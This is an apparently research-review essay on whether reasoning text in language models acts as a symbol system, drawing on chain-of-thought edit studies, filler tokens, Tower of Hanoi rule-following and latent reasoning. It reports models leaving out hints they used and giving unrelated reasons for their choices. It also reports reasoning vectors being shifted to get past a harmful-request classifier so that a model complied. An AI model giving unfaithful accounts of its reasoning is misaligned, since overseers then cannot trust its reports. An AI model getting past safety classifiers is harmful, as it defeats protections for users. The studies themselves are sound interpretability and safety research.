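In multiplication, 7,383 of 9,999 edits led to the predicted answer, and the success rate on grids was higher. About half of the 2,616 failures were what Zhu and colleagues call shortcuts. In one case, they changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The model used the 9 to calculate the next digit but still wrote the product as 7,967,000. It had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1, without using the digits it had written. Under Newell's later definition, the 9 designated a carry for the process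 that wrote the next digit, but nothing for the process that wrote the product.

Zhu and colleagues trained their model on a fixed procedure, so their results show that a network can use its tokens as variables, but ordinary models may not. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested two Qwen3 models that had no such training. Each problem listed facts about made-up names, in the form "The r of X is Y". The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down each name it reached. When the experimenters replaced one of the names the model had written, the larger model's answer changed to the one at the end of the new chain in 88.2% of cases.

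They also left the text unchanged and replaced only the activations at the written name with those from a run in which the model had written a different name. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, and they conclude that editing text overstates how much the answer depends on the written step. But they replaced the activations at layer 8 of 36, so later positions could still get the original name from earlier layers. Editing the text is also the more relevant test of whether the written names are symbols.

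The smaller model depended less on what it wrote. Replacing its activations produced the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases for chains of two facts and 29.7% for chains of six. Editing the text did so 9 to 19 percentage points more often. In a weak model, a written step may therefore be correct but have little effect on the answer.

### Steps that a model can do without

A model is more likely to follow an edited step if it can't get the answer any other way. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested 12 models, without their reasoning modes, on four tasks in which a written structure determines the answer by a fixed rule. They checked whether the model's answer fitted the structure it had written, then edited the structure and checked again. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, varied greatly by task:

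| Task | What the model writes first | Answer fits its own text | Answer fits the edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading a chemistry answer | True or false for each item on a list | 83% | 83% |
| Checking a statement against a table | A database query | 66% | 77% |
| Checking a factual claim | Answers to smaller questions | 45% | 12% |
| Predicting a program's output | The variables' values at each step | 74% | 17% |

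A grade is the sum of the points for the items, so the model needs the list to calculate it. The prompt for the last task, however, contains the whole program and its input, so a model that is good at code can work out the output directly. Larger Qwen models tended to depart further from an edited program trace, as we would expect if they could get the answer without it.

To test whether the models had taken the edits for mistakes, Somov and colleagues told some of them to treat the written structure as the ultimate truth, but this hardly helped. On the program task, Qwen3-8B's answers fitted the text both before and after the edit in 30% of cases, with or without the instruction. Having the model pass the structure to an ordinary program that calculated the answer nearly closed the gap on all four tasks. The edited values then designated something for the program, while the model only had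 to copy them.

Departing from an edited step can also be sensible. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine models, on problems that all nine could solve. The models nearly always recovered. In one problem, the task was to find a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original (the answer is 64). When the experimenters inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, the model wrote that this was "not quite right" and went back to the condition in the problem. After an inserted Wikipedia passage, it wrote that the text was about slavery and the Civil War, then returned to the numbers.

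The inserted sentences did not change the model's answers, but they did change what it wrote before answering, and its responses fitted what the sentences meant. This supports designation, because the model could only correct the false rule by comparing it with the problem.

They also found that the style of a text can affect how a model continues, even if its statements stay the same, which counts against a simple reading of the text. They had a second model paraphrase the reasoning so far, keeping its content but making it sound more confident. This reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the other changes, including the false facts. The share of later sentences that expressed doubt fell to about 8%, half the usual level, and most models stopped reasoning sooner.

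The effect of an edit also depends on where in the reasoning it comes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) changed a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to 5. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when these numbers came before it had settled on an answer, and in 95% when they came afterwards. Much of the later text rechecks work that is still intact further up, so the model can ignore errors there. The experiment is less informative about designation than the others because it recorded only whether the answer stayed the same, and a changed answer may have resulted from confusion.

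### Sentences that work as plans

Many reasoning models write long texts in which few sentences are calculations. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a single decision into the reasoning of three such models. For example, when a model was asked to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, they inserted a sentence with a decision to avoid Einstein and a reason for it. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of lists without the insertion. With it, the name appeared in 26% to 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and 7% to 14% of those by two Qwen3 models, depending on the reason given.

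This is interpretation in Newell and Simon's sense, because the sentence designates something to do and the model usually does it. One particular name was also absent after the insertion, as predicted, so the insertion did more than disturb the model.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer when nobody tampers with the text. They had a version of DeepSeek-R1 continue its reasoning 100 times from each sentence, and compared the final answers with those it reached when it had written something different at that point. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers more than calculations did.

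For example, in one problem the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading for an answer of 20. In its 13th sentence it switched to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Later the model worked out that 20 was wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and a leading zero doesn't count.

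Calculations may score low on this measure even when the model uses them. A competent model working on the coin problem writes "51" almost every time, so the method would produce few alternatives to compare it with and show little effect on the answer. But if someone changed the 51 to 61, the answer might well change. Bogdan and colleagues point out that an earlier plan can already determine what a calculation will be.

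The importance of a sentence is also hard to judge by reading it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two sentences from one solution to a geometry problem. In both, the model writes that it may have made a mistake and will check. The first made no difference to its chance of reaching its eventual answer, but the second, which led it to find a wrong sign in one point's coordinates, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Sentences with a large effect were rare, though more common on hard problems. Other language models, asked to pick them out from the text, did better than a simple baseline but missed much of what could be predicted. This isn't evidence against a symbol system, because two similar checks in a computer program can also differ in whether they catch an error.

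### Tokens that only provide computation

Some tokens help a model even though they have no relevant content. The usual example is a row of dots between a question and its answer, which researchers call filler tokens. But in an early study, Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only with training designed for the task.

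Some larger models benefit without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) had DeepSeek V3 solve problems without writing any steps, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" It got 31% right without filler and 61% with it. Dots, counting and the alphabet generally worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less.

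Brauer and colleagues could often read the intermediate results, such as 81 for da, from the activations at the filler positions. These stored results also affected the output. When the researchers copied the keys and values at these positions from one problem into a second, the model gave the first problem's answer in only 6.4% of cases, but on average that answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's candidates.

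In this case any symbol for 81 is in the activations. A dot doesn't designate 81, since it would be the same dot if da were 90. The dots also don't add steps in sequence, as a written result does. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate results formed across the layers in the same order as when the model answered without filler, but were spread over more positions.

Ordinary reasoning may contain filler too. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes experiments that changed a prompt, kept the written response the same and measured how the probabilities of the response's tokens shifted. A substantial part of the prompt change's influence passed through the activations at the question, spaces and punctuation marks rather than through the words that express the reasoning. Editing those words would miss this part.

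More radically, the meaning of whole reasoning texts may be irrelevant. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. One model learned only from solutions. Another learned from solutions preceded by a record of a search by A\*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. For a third, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

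| Training texts | Mazes solved | Correct solutions that followed a valid search record |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Matching records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Shuffled records | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on shuffled records wrote what looked like a search, but the cells named in that text didn't designate cells in the maze the model was solving. The extra tokens may have helped it as dots help DeepSeek, or the long texts may have made training more effective. Further training that rewarded correct solutions raised its score to 99.5%, but it still didn't write a single valid record. Such training could have produced a private code like Levy and colleagues' shifted list of numbers, but the experiment didn't test for one.

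These results show that meaningful steps aren't necessary for this task. The model with matching records may still have used them, because nobody edited a record to see whether the path changed. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried mixtures of matching and shuffled records. Accuracy fell as they added shuffled records and recovered only when these made up most of the data. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning, but the initial fall is hard to explain if the content of the records made no difference.

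### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Something a model never mentions in its reasoning can also influence its answer. In the usual experiment, the prompt for a multiple-choice question contains a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. The model then chooses B more often, but gives other reasons for its choice. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated such omissions in 2023. According to Brauer and colleagues, later work by Chen and colleagues found that the rate at which reasoning models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20%, though much higher in some settings.

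The hint works as a symbol in these experiments because it is part of the token stream and the answer changes to the option it names. The generated steps omit the hint, which suggests that they may have done little to produce the answer. An experimenter would have to edit the steps as well to confirm that.

Hao and colleagues then asked their models why Einstein was missing from the list. The models acknowledged the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases when it was hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it was milder. Otherwise they tended to give unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

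Newell requires that a system create an expression in a way that depends on what the expression designates. A stated reason doesn't meet this condition if the model would have written it whatever the real cause was. The sentence about a range of fields can still affect what the model writes next, for instance if the user asks for a revised list, but it doesn't designate the cause of Einstein's absence.

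## Does the model reliably carry out the rules written in its text?

A language model often uses a written "51" as the number 51. A symbol system must also carry out the rules that some of its expressions state. A model that correctly subtracts 1 in the coin problem might make a mistake on the thousandth line of a long calculation, or when the rule is written in unfamiliar notation. If such mistakes are common, the model and its text may only resemble a symbol system.

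### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized neural networks as theories of the mind. They argued that the mind has a classical architecture, meaning that its representations have parts and its processes respond to that structure. The representation of "John loves Mary", for example, literally contains the representation of "Mary". A classical system can also have a rule that derives P from any expression of the form "P and Q", whatever P and Q mean.

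Their main evidence was systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A classical system explains this because it handles both sentences with the same parts and processes. In a network that only associates whole items, either ability could exist without the other.

This led to a dilemma for neural networks. A network can't explain systematicity unless it has both structured representations and processes that respond to their structure. But a network that has both is just one way to build a classical system, so studying it teaches us about the mind's hardware and not about thought. Smolensky tried to escape this dilemma by claiming that networks approximate symbolic rules.

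Generated text has parts, but it is an open question whether the forward passes that read it respond to its form. A rule about form should apply regardless of subject matter, yet every word in the context can influence what a model writes next. For example, the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. The same argument about dogs would conclude that dogs are flowers. Griffiths and colleagues noted that background knowledge, such as the fact that roses are flowers, misleads both people and models, so neither responds to form alone.

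### How errors add up in the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test because its rules are simple and its solutions can be very long. A stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

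*Planning with Transformers* (2026) shows how text can contain this procedure. The text starts with one instruction, to move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3. The model should respond with three smaller instructions: move two disks from peg 1 to peg 2, move disk 3 to peg 3, and move the two disks from peg 2 to peg 3. It then expands the next unfinished instruction in the same way until only single moves remain. This is interpretation in Newell and Simon's sense, provided the model responds correctly every time.

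If each move is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole solution is correct with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% accuracy per move | Success at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

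A model can therefore apply the rule correctly almost every time and still fail nearly every long puzzle.

### The Apple study and its critics

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

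The Apple researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. The same happened with Checker Jumping, in which rows of red and blue checkers must swap places by sliding and jumping. This is strong evidence that those models did not reliably carry out rules in their text.

A small, constant error rate doesn't explain the results. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time should solve eight about 66% of the time if its error rate per move stays the same, but DeepSeek-R1 solved eight in 18.2% of attempts. It did even worse at a temperature of zero, so random sampling wasn't the main cause. Claude's first mistake came after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. This is odd because the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle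 for 10.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, objected to the scoring. Some models had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long", and the scoring counted this as a failure. Some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

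Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the largest Hanoi ones, but their main result still holds. By Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, well under the 64,000 the models could write. The models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, which stopping early would not explain. The models' programs show that they knew the procedure, but an ordinary computer would have to run those programs.

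A model may also fail to detect that it has broken a rule. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, to solve the puzzle with seven disks. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued for another 40 moves and then wrote that all the disks were on the last peg.

The Apple test was harder in one way than it looks, because the required answer listed the moves but not the positions of the disks. The rules apply to those positions, which a model had to work out from earlier moves and did not have to write down.

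### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues changed the procedure so that the positions were always in the text. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without a reasoning mode, and asked it for one move per call. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current positions and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new positions, which a program inserted into the next prompt.

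The program repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were very long or had the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the correct one wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, which raises the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle from practically zero to about 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

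Voting depends on tokens being discrete. Two answers either match or don't, so a program can count them, whereas two vectors would nearly always differ slightly. The result shows that a model can be part of a system that carries out a written rule exactly. But the program kept the positions, deleted the history and counted the votes, much as a decoding loop helped Gemini apply its 2,027 rules. The model read a strategy in English and applied it to one position at a time.

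### Errors that voting can't remove

Voting fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) compared the Tower of Hanoi with Checker Jumping, again with one move per call and the strategy in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move in puzzles with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 almost always got most moves right, but in large puzzles they got a few moves wrong more than half the time. On those moves, they usually chose the right move but miscopied a long row of identical letters. Typically, o4-mini left out an R and GPT-5.2 added a B.

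With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers on each side but none with 13. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves at a time whenever its answers disagreed, and combined predictions that started from different positions. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a longer calculation without dividing it into separate model calls. MD5 is a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code through 64 rounds of arithmetic on four numbers. One early mistake changes the whole code, so a model can't guess the code. Software tools did the arithmetic, but gpt-oss-120b had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy the four numbers from each call to the next.

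Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 were correct. Another 71 runs never produced one, though some of these were development runs that the researchers had aborted. If errors were independent, the completed runs would imply an accuracy of about 99.75% per call, and all 105 runs about 99.2%. But the errors weren't purely random, since seven long runs skipped from round 39 to round 48 and no successful run did. In a harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic instead of the tools, with a vote among three answers, and the two copies could still complete the calculation.

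The model's success also depended on where its earlier reasoning appeared in the prompt. The model did well when this reasoning was in the channel that OpenAI's format provides for it. When Pai and Xian put the same text in an ordinary message, the model usually failed within the first 24 calls. The rules for MD5 don't involve channels, so a system that followed only those rules would have continued correctly.

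In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro attempted nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once the puzzles passed a certain size. Utsho and colleagues take abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect true algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually. This argument is weak in the case of the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that followed the algorithm throughout, with 99.9% accuracy per move, would succeed 60% of the time with nine disks but only 13% of the time with 11.

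*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models did worse on simplified Sokoban puzzles when the solution needed more than 25 moves. But a model has to find the plan itself in these puzzles, so the failures are weaker evidence about whether it can follow a rule. All these studies used models older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may manage much longer procedures.

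### Noise, notation and familiarity

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for failures on long, repetitive tasks. They gave Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and shuffled the numbers on the disks so that a memorized solution wouldn't work. The models carried out short sequences of moves well, but accuracy again collapsed on long ones.

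They propose that attention always gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. Over a long text these small errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. If the error can go in two independent directions, their formula for the accuracy on a task of length c becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Independent errors that gave the same 98% at length 50 would leave it at 96% and 93%. The general formula fitted most of the results on eight tasks, while the assumption of independent errors fitted poorly. This is close to what Smolensky wanted, a lower-level account of where a symbolic rule stops working, although Raju and Netrapalli estimated r from the models' answers and didn't derive it from the weights.

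The formula failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition. It worked again once the prompt made the model split the numbers into digits and follow a stated method. The researchers suspect that without these instructions, the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, a model that usually gets the right sum may not be following the textbook rule, though it behaves like a noisy version of that rule once the rule is in the text.

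How often the models make mistakes depends on the notation. All three were worse at adding binary numbers than decimal ones, although the rules for binary addition are simpler. Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied much more accurately when the prompt had it label each digit with its place. With labels, it was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was without them. An ordinary multiplication program wouldn't need labels to keep track of the digits.

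Familiarity with a puzzle may also matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, even though one version of that puzzle takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing is rarer on the web. But each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while River Crossing requires a search, so the difference might have little to do with familiarity.

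### Does chain of thought only imitate reasoning?

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue that a chain of thought imitates the form of reasoning. In their view, asking a model to think step by step makes it produce text like the worked solutions in its training data. They contrast this with true reasoning, which combines known rules in new ways, handles abstract variables regardless of what they stand for, and generalizes to problems with a new structure. They report no experiments, but they predict, for example, that a model that can add three-digit numbers by imitating the usual steps would fail at arithmetic in a radically different system of symbols.

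Later results count against a strong version of this view. Gemini's 2,027 rules used an invented set of symbols, though each rule was only a lookup. The training data can't have contained the calculations for Pai and Xian's random MD5 inputs, and a memorized solution wouldn't work for shuffled disks. We say people are following a rule when they apply the long division they learned at school to new numbers. A defender could call it imitation when a model applies a procedure from its training data to new values, but imitation in that sense isn't an alternative to following rules.

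A weaker version is more plausible. Shao and Cheng also predict that models will be sensitive to how a problem is phrased, and the effects of labels, repeated letters and reasoning channels are examples of this. They are evidence that the model doesn't respond to form alone, although it may still follow the rule most of the time.

### Writing a proof and checking it

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). There was no earlier proof to imitate, so imitation could explain at most the individual steps. But Alpöge says he guided the approach until near the end, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*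 (November 2026), so the proof doesn't show what Claude would have found alone.

The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it by computer, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Checking probably exposed mistakes along the way, which Claude or someone else then repaired. If one line in a million had been wrong at random and nobody had corrected any, the chance of a flawless text would have been about 4 in 100 million. The correct proof therefore doesn't show that a model can follow formal rules millions of times without a mistake.

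Writing a valid formal expression is therefore different from executing one. The finished proof shows that people and a model could together write a text that obeys Lean's rules, but conventional software applied those rules to every line. Lean is classical in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense because it applies the same rule to any expression of the right form, whatever the expression is about. The text of the proof belongs to a symbol system in the strictest sense, but Lean is what interprets it reliably. The same distinction between writing and executing applies to the programs that Lawsen's models wrote for the Tower of Hanoi.

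### Would people pass the same test?

A person who had to write out 1,023 moves without a board would probably make mistakes too. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered this kind of objection by arguing that limits of memory and attention, not the rules people know, keep anyone from understanding a sentence of a million words. As evidence, they pointed out that people do better with more time, or with pencil and paper. On a classical theory, such help gives a person more memory to work with without changing the rules.

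Some extra resources help models carry out rules. The models in the Apple study failed even though they could have generated more tokens. But writing down the positions, isolating each move and voting allowed a weaker model to complete a million moves, which suggests that the limit was in keeping track of the puzzle and not in applying the rule. The errors in Checker Jumping are harder to explain this way, because the model saw the whole board, had only one move to make and repeated the same mistake. Still, people also miscount long rows of identical letters, and we don't conclude that they can't follow the rule for moving a checker.

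A test that allows no errors would exclude people as well as models. A fairer test is whether a system tends to notice and correct its departures from the rule, which Geiger and colleagues suggested as a way to decide which computation a system implements. The results are mixed. Reasoning models usually rejected the false rules that von Recum and colleagues inserted into their text, but Qwen3-4B continued for 40 moves after illegally placing a large disk on a smaller one. A fair comparison would show a person only the list of moves, because someone with real disks would probably have noticed the error.

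## Can a model reason without sampling tokens?

Long written procedures are slow as well as error-prone, so researchers have looked for ways to let a model reason without writing. In latent reasoning, a model carries a computation forward in vectors instead of sampling a token at each step. If this works as well as a chain of thought, reasoning doesn't require discrete tokens. Generated text might then be a symbol system in today's models only because developers happened to build them that way.

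### Three designs for latent reasoning

After an ordinary model samples a token, it feeds the token's embedding, the learned vector that represents it, into the bottom of the network. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a design called Coconut that skips sampling and uses the top layer's vector as the next input. The model can therefore return an intermediate result to the bottom of the network without writing it as text. A marker token after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to text after a fixed number of these steps.

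Coconut trains a model on written solutions in stages. In the first stage, the model trains on the full text. In each later stage, latent steps replace one more written step, starting from the beginning, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. The training doesn't specify what the vectors in the latent steps should contain, so they only have to help the model predict that text.

Looped models, such as GPT-6 Astra, instead run their layers repeatedly, passing the vectors at all positions from each loop to the next. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, called Ouro, on ordinary text. After each loop, a small added component called the exit gate gives a probability of stopping. If these probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the chance of having stopped by the third loop is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.82, so a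 model with a threshold of 0.8 stops there. During training, the layers learn to predict the next token after every loop, and a penalty keeps the gate from always choosing the maximum number of loops. Looping adds computation between tokens, but Ouro still samples a token after the last loop.

Coconut's latent steps involve no randomness, but *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds it back. The network computes an average and a spread for each number in the next vector, and the program draws the vector at random from that distribution. The model can stop after any step, and it samples no ordinary token until it starts the answer. Training gives each chain of vectors a reward equal to the quality of the answer multiplied by e^(−0.03T), where T is the number of steps, and aims to make each chain's probability proportional to its reward. If two chains lead to equally good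 answers in 2 and 12 steps, the shorter one should be e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely. The model thus keeps several good ways of reaching an answer instead of settling on the best one.

### How one vector can hold several branches

The main advantage researchers claim for latent steps is that one vector can hold several possibilities at once, which they call superposition. Suppose a town has one-way streets from S to P, S to Q, P to R, Q to T and T to U, and a separate street from W to V. Which of U and V can a driver reach from S? A model that follows one route in text has to write either "P" or "Q" first. If it picks P, it reaches a dead end at R and has to go back.

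Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, constructed a two-layer transformer that follows all the routes together. Each place has its own vector, at right angles to all the others, and each latent step is a sum of these vectors, scaled to length one:

| Latent step | Places in the vector | Weight of each place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1 |
| 1 | S, P, Q | 0.58 |
| 2 | S, P, Q, R, T | 0.45 |
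| 3 | S, P, Q, R, T, U | 0.41 |

The first layer collects the two ends of each street at one position. In the second layer, attention finds the streets that start at a place in the current vector and adds their far ends. A filter then deletes places with very small weights and makes the other weights equal. To answer, the network compares the last vector with the two candidates, U and V. U has a weight of 0.41 and V has none.

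According to the theorem, this works for any graph up to a chosen size in D latent steps, where D is the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between any two places. In the best known result for a fixed-depth transformer that writes text, the number of steps grows with n², where n is the number of places. However, nobody has proved that text needs that many steps, and the latent construction needs a vector wide enough to give every vocabulary item its own direction.

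The filter puts each place either in the vector or out of it, so the vector amounts to a list of places. The network applies one rule, adding every place that a street leads to from a place already on the list. This is a symbolic procedure, although it uses no tokens between question and answer. If latent reasoning of this kind succeeded, the symbols would still exist, but in the activations instead of the text.

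Training can produce something similar. A two-layer network that Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained from scratch answered nearly all questions of this type correctly using latent steps. With written steps, the same network got about 75% right and a 12-layer network got 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. The training examples showed only the best route, but the vectors also contained other places reachable by that step.

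### Do the latent steps do the work?

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 in several ways, which allows a comparison at equal model size. GSM8k consists of school mathematics problems, and ProsQA of logic questions that require a search through a graph:

| What the model does before answering | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Writes out steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Takes latent steps (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
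| Reads identical pause tokens, after the same staged training | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Nothing, after the same staged training | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Nothing, after training on answers alone | 16.5% | 76.7% |

On ProsQA, nearly all of Coconut's advantage over text came from the staged training, since a model with no latent steps did almost as well. The vectors did help on mathematics, where replacing them with pause tokens lowered the score by 10 points. Coconut still scored almost 9 points lower on mathematics than the model that wrote out its steps, though it generated only about 8 tokens and latent steps per problem, compared with 25 tokens for the text model.

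Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the latent steps from four fine-tuned Coconut models without retraining them. Accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. When they converted the latent vectors into probabilities for words, the final answer was the leading candidate from the start. They conclude that the model finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it forward. Models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task needed the latent steps. In a two-layer model, the latent vectors gave weight to several possible next steps, and removing the latent steps reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Models with the same design can therefore differ in whether they rely on their latent vectors.

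Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested larger models in December 2025, in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason on a synthetic logic task, some with text and some with Coconut. They then gave the models multiple-choice knowledge questions, but swapped in the reasoning from a different question:

| Model | Text: own steps, then swapped | Coconut: own steps, then swapped |
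|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% |

The models' answers depended heavily on the text but hardly at all on the latent vectors. In a related test, the researchers shifted the reasoning vectors just enough that a small classifier no longer recognized a request as harmful. This got Llama 3 to comply in 50% of cases when it reasoned in text and 5% when it used Coconut. For Qwen the difference was small, 11.9% against 9.6%.

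This is good evidence that the vectors did little for these questions, but weaker evidence about latent reasoning in general. The models had learned their latent steps on logic puzzles, and many knowledge questions need no steps. The text from another question may also have contained that question's answer, which would make it unusually disruptive.

In the adversarial part of the study, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a shortcut during Coconut training by pairing each question with a passage full of details related to the correct answer. The trained model scored nearly 100% when such a passage pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and nearly 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the latent steps, because the model followed the passage much less often after the first round of training, which used only text. But later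 rounds also gave the model more time to learn the shortcut, and the study didn't include a model trained on text alone for the same length of time.

### Why blends collapse in existing models

Another approach, Soft Thinking, gets latent steps from an existing model without further training. It feeds back an average of the token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability. If "P" has a probability of 0.6 and "Q" has 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding for "P" plus 0.4 times the embedding for "Q".

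Existing models treat such a blend almost as a single token. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced a blend with its most probable token in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the resulting vectors had an average similarity of 0.996 out of 1 to those the blend produced. Most blends were already close to one token, and others combined alternatives that barely differ as lines of reasoning, such as two kinds of bracket.

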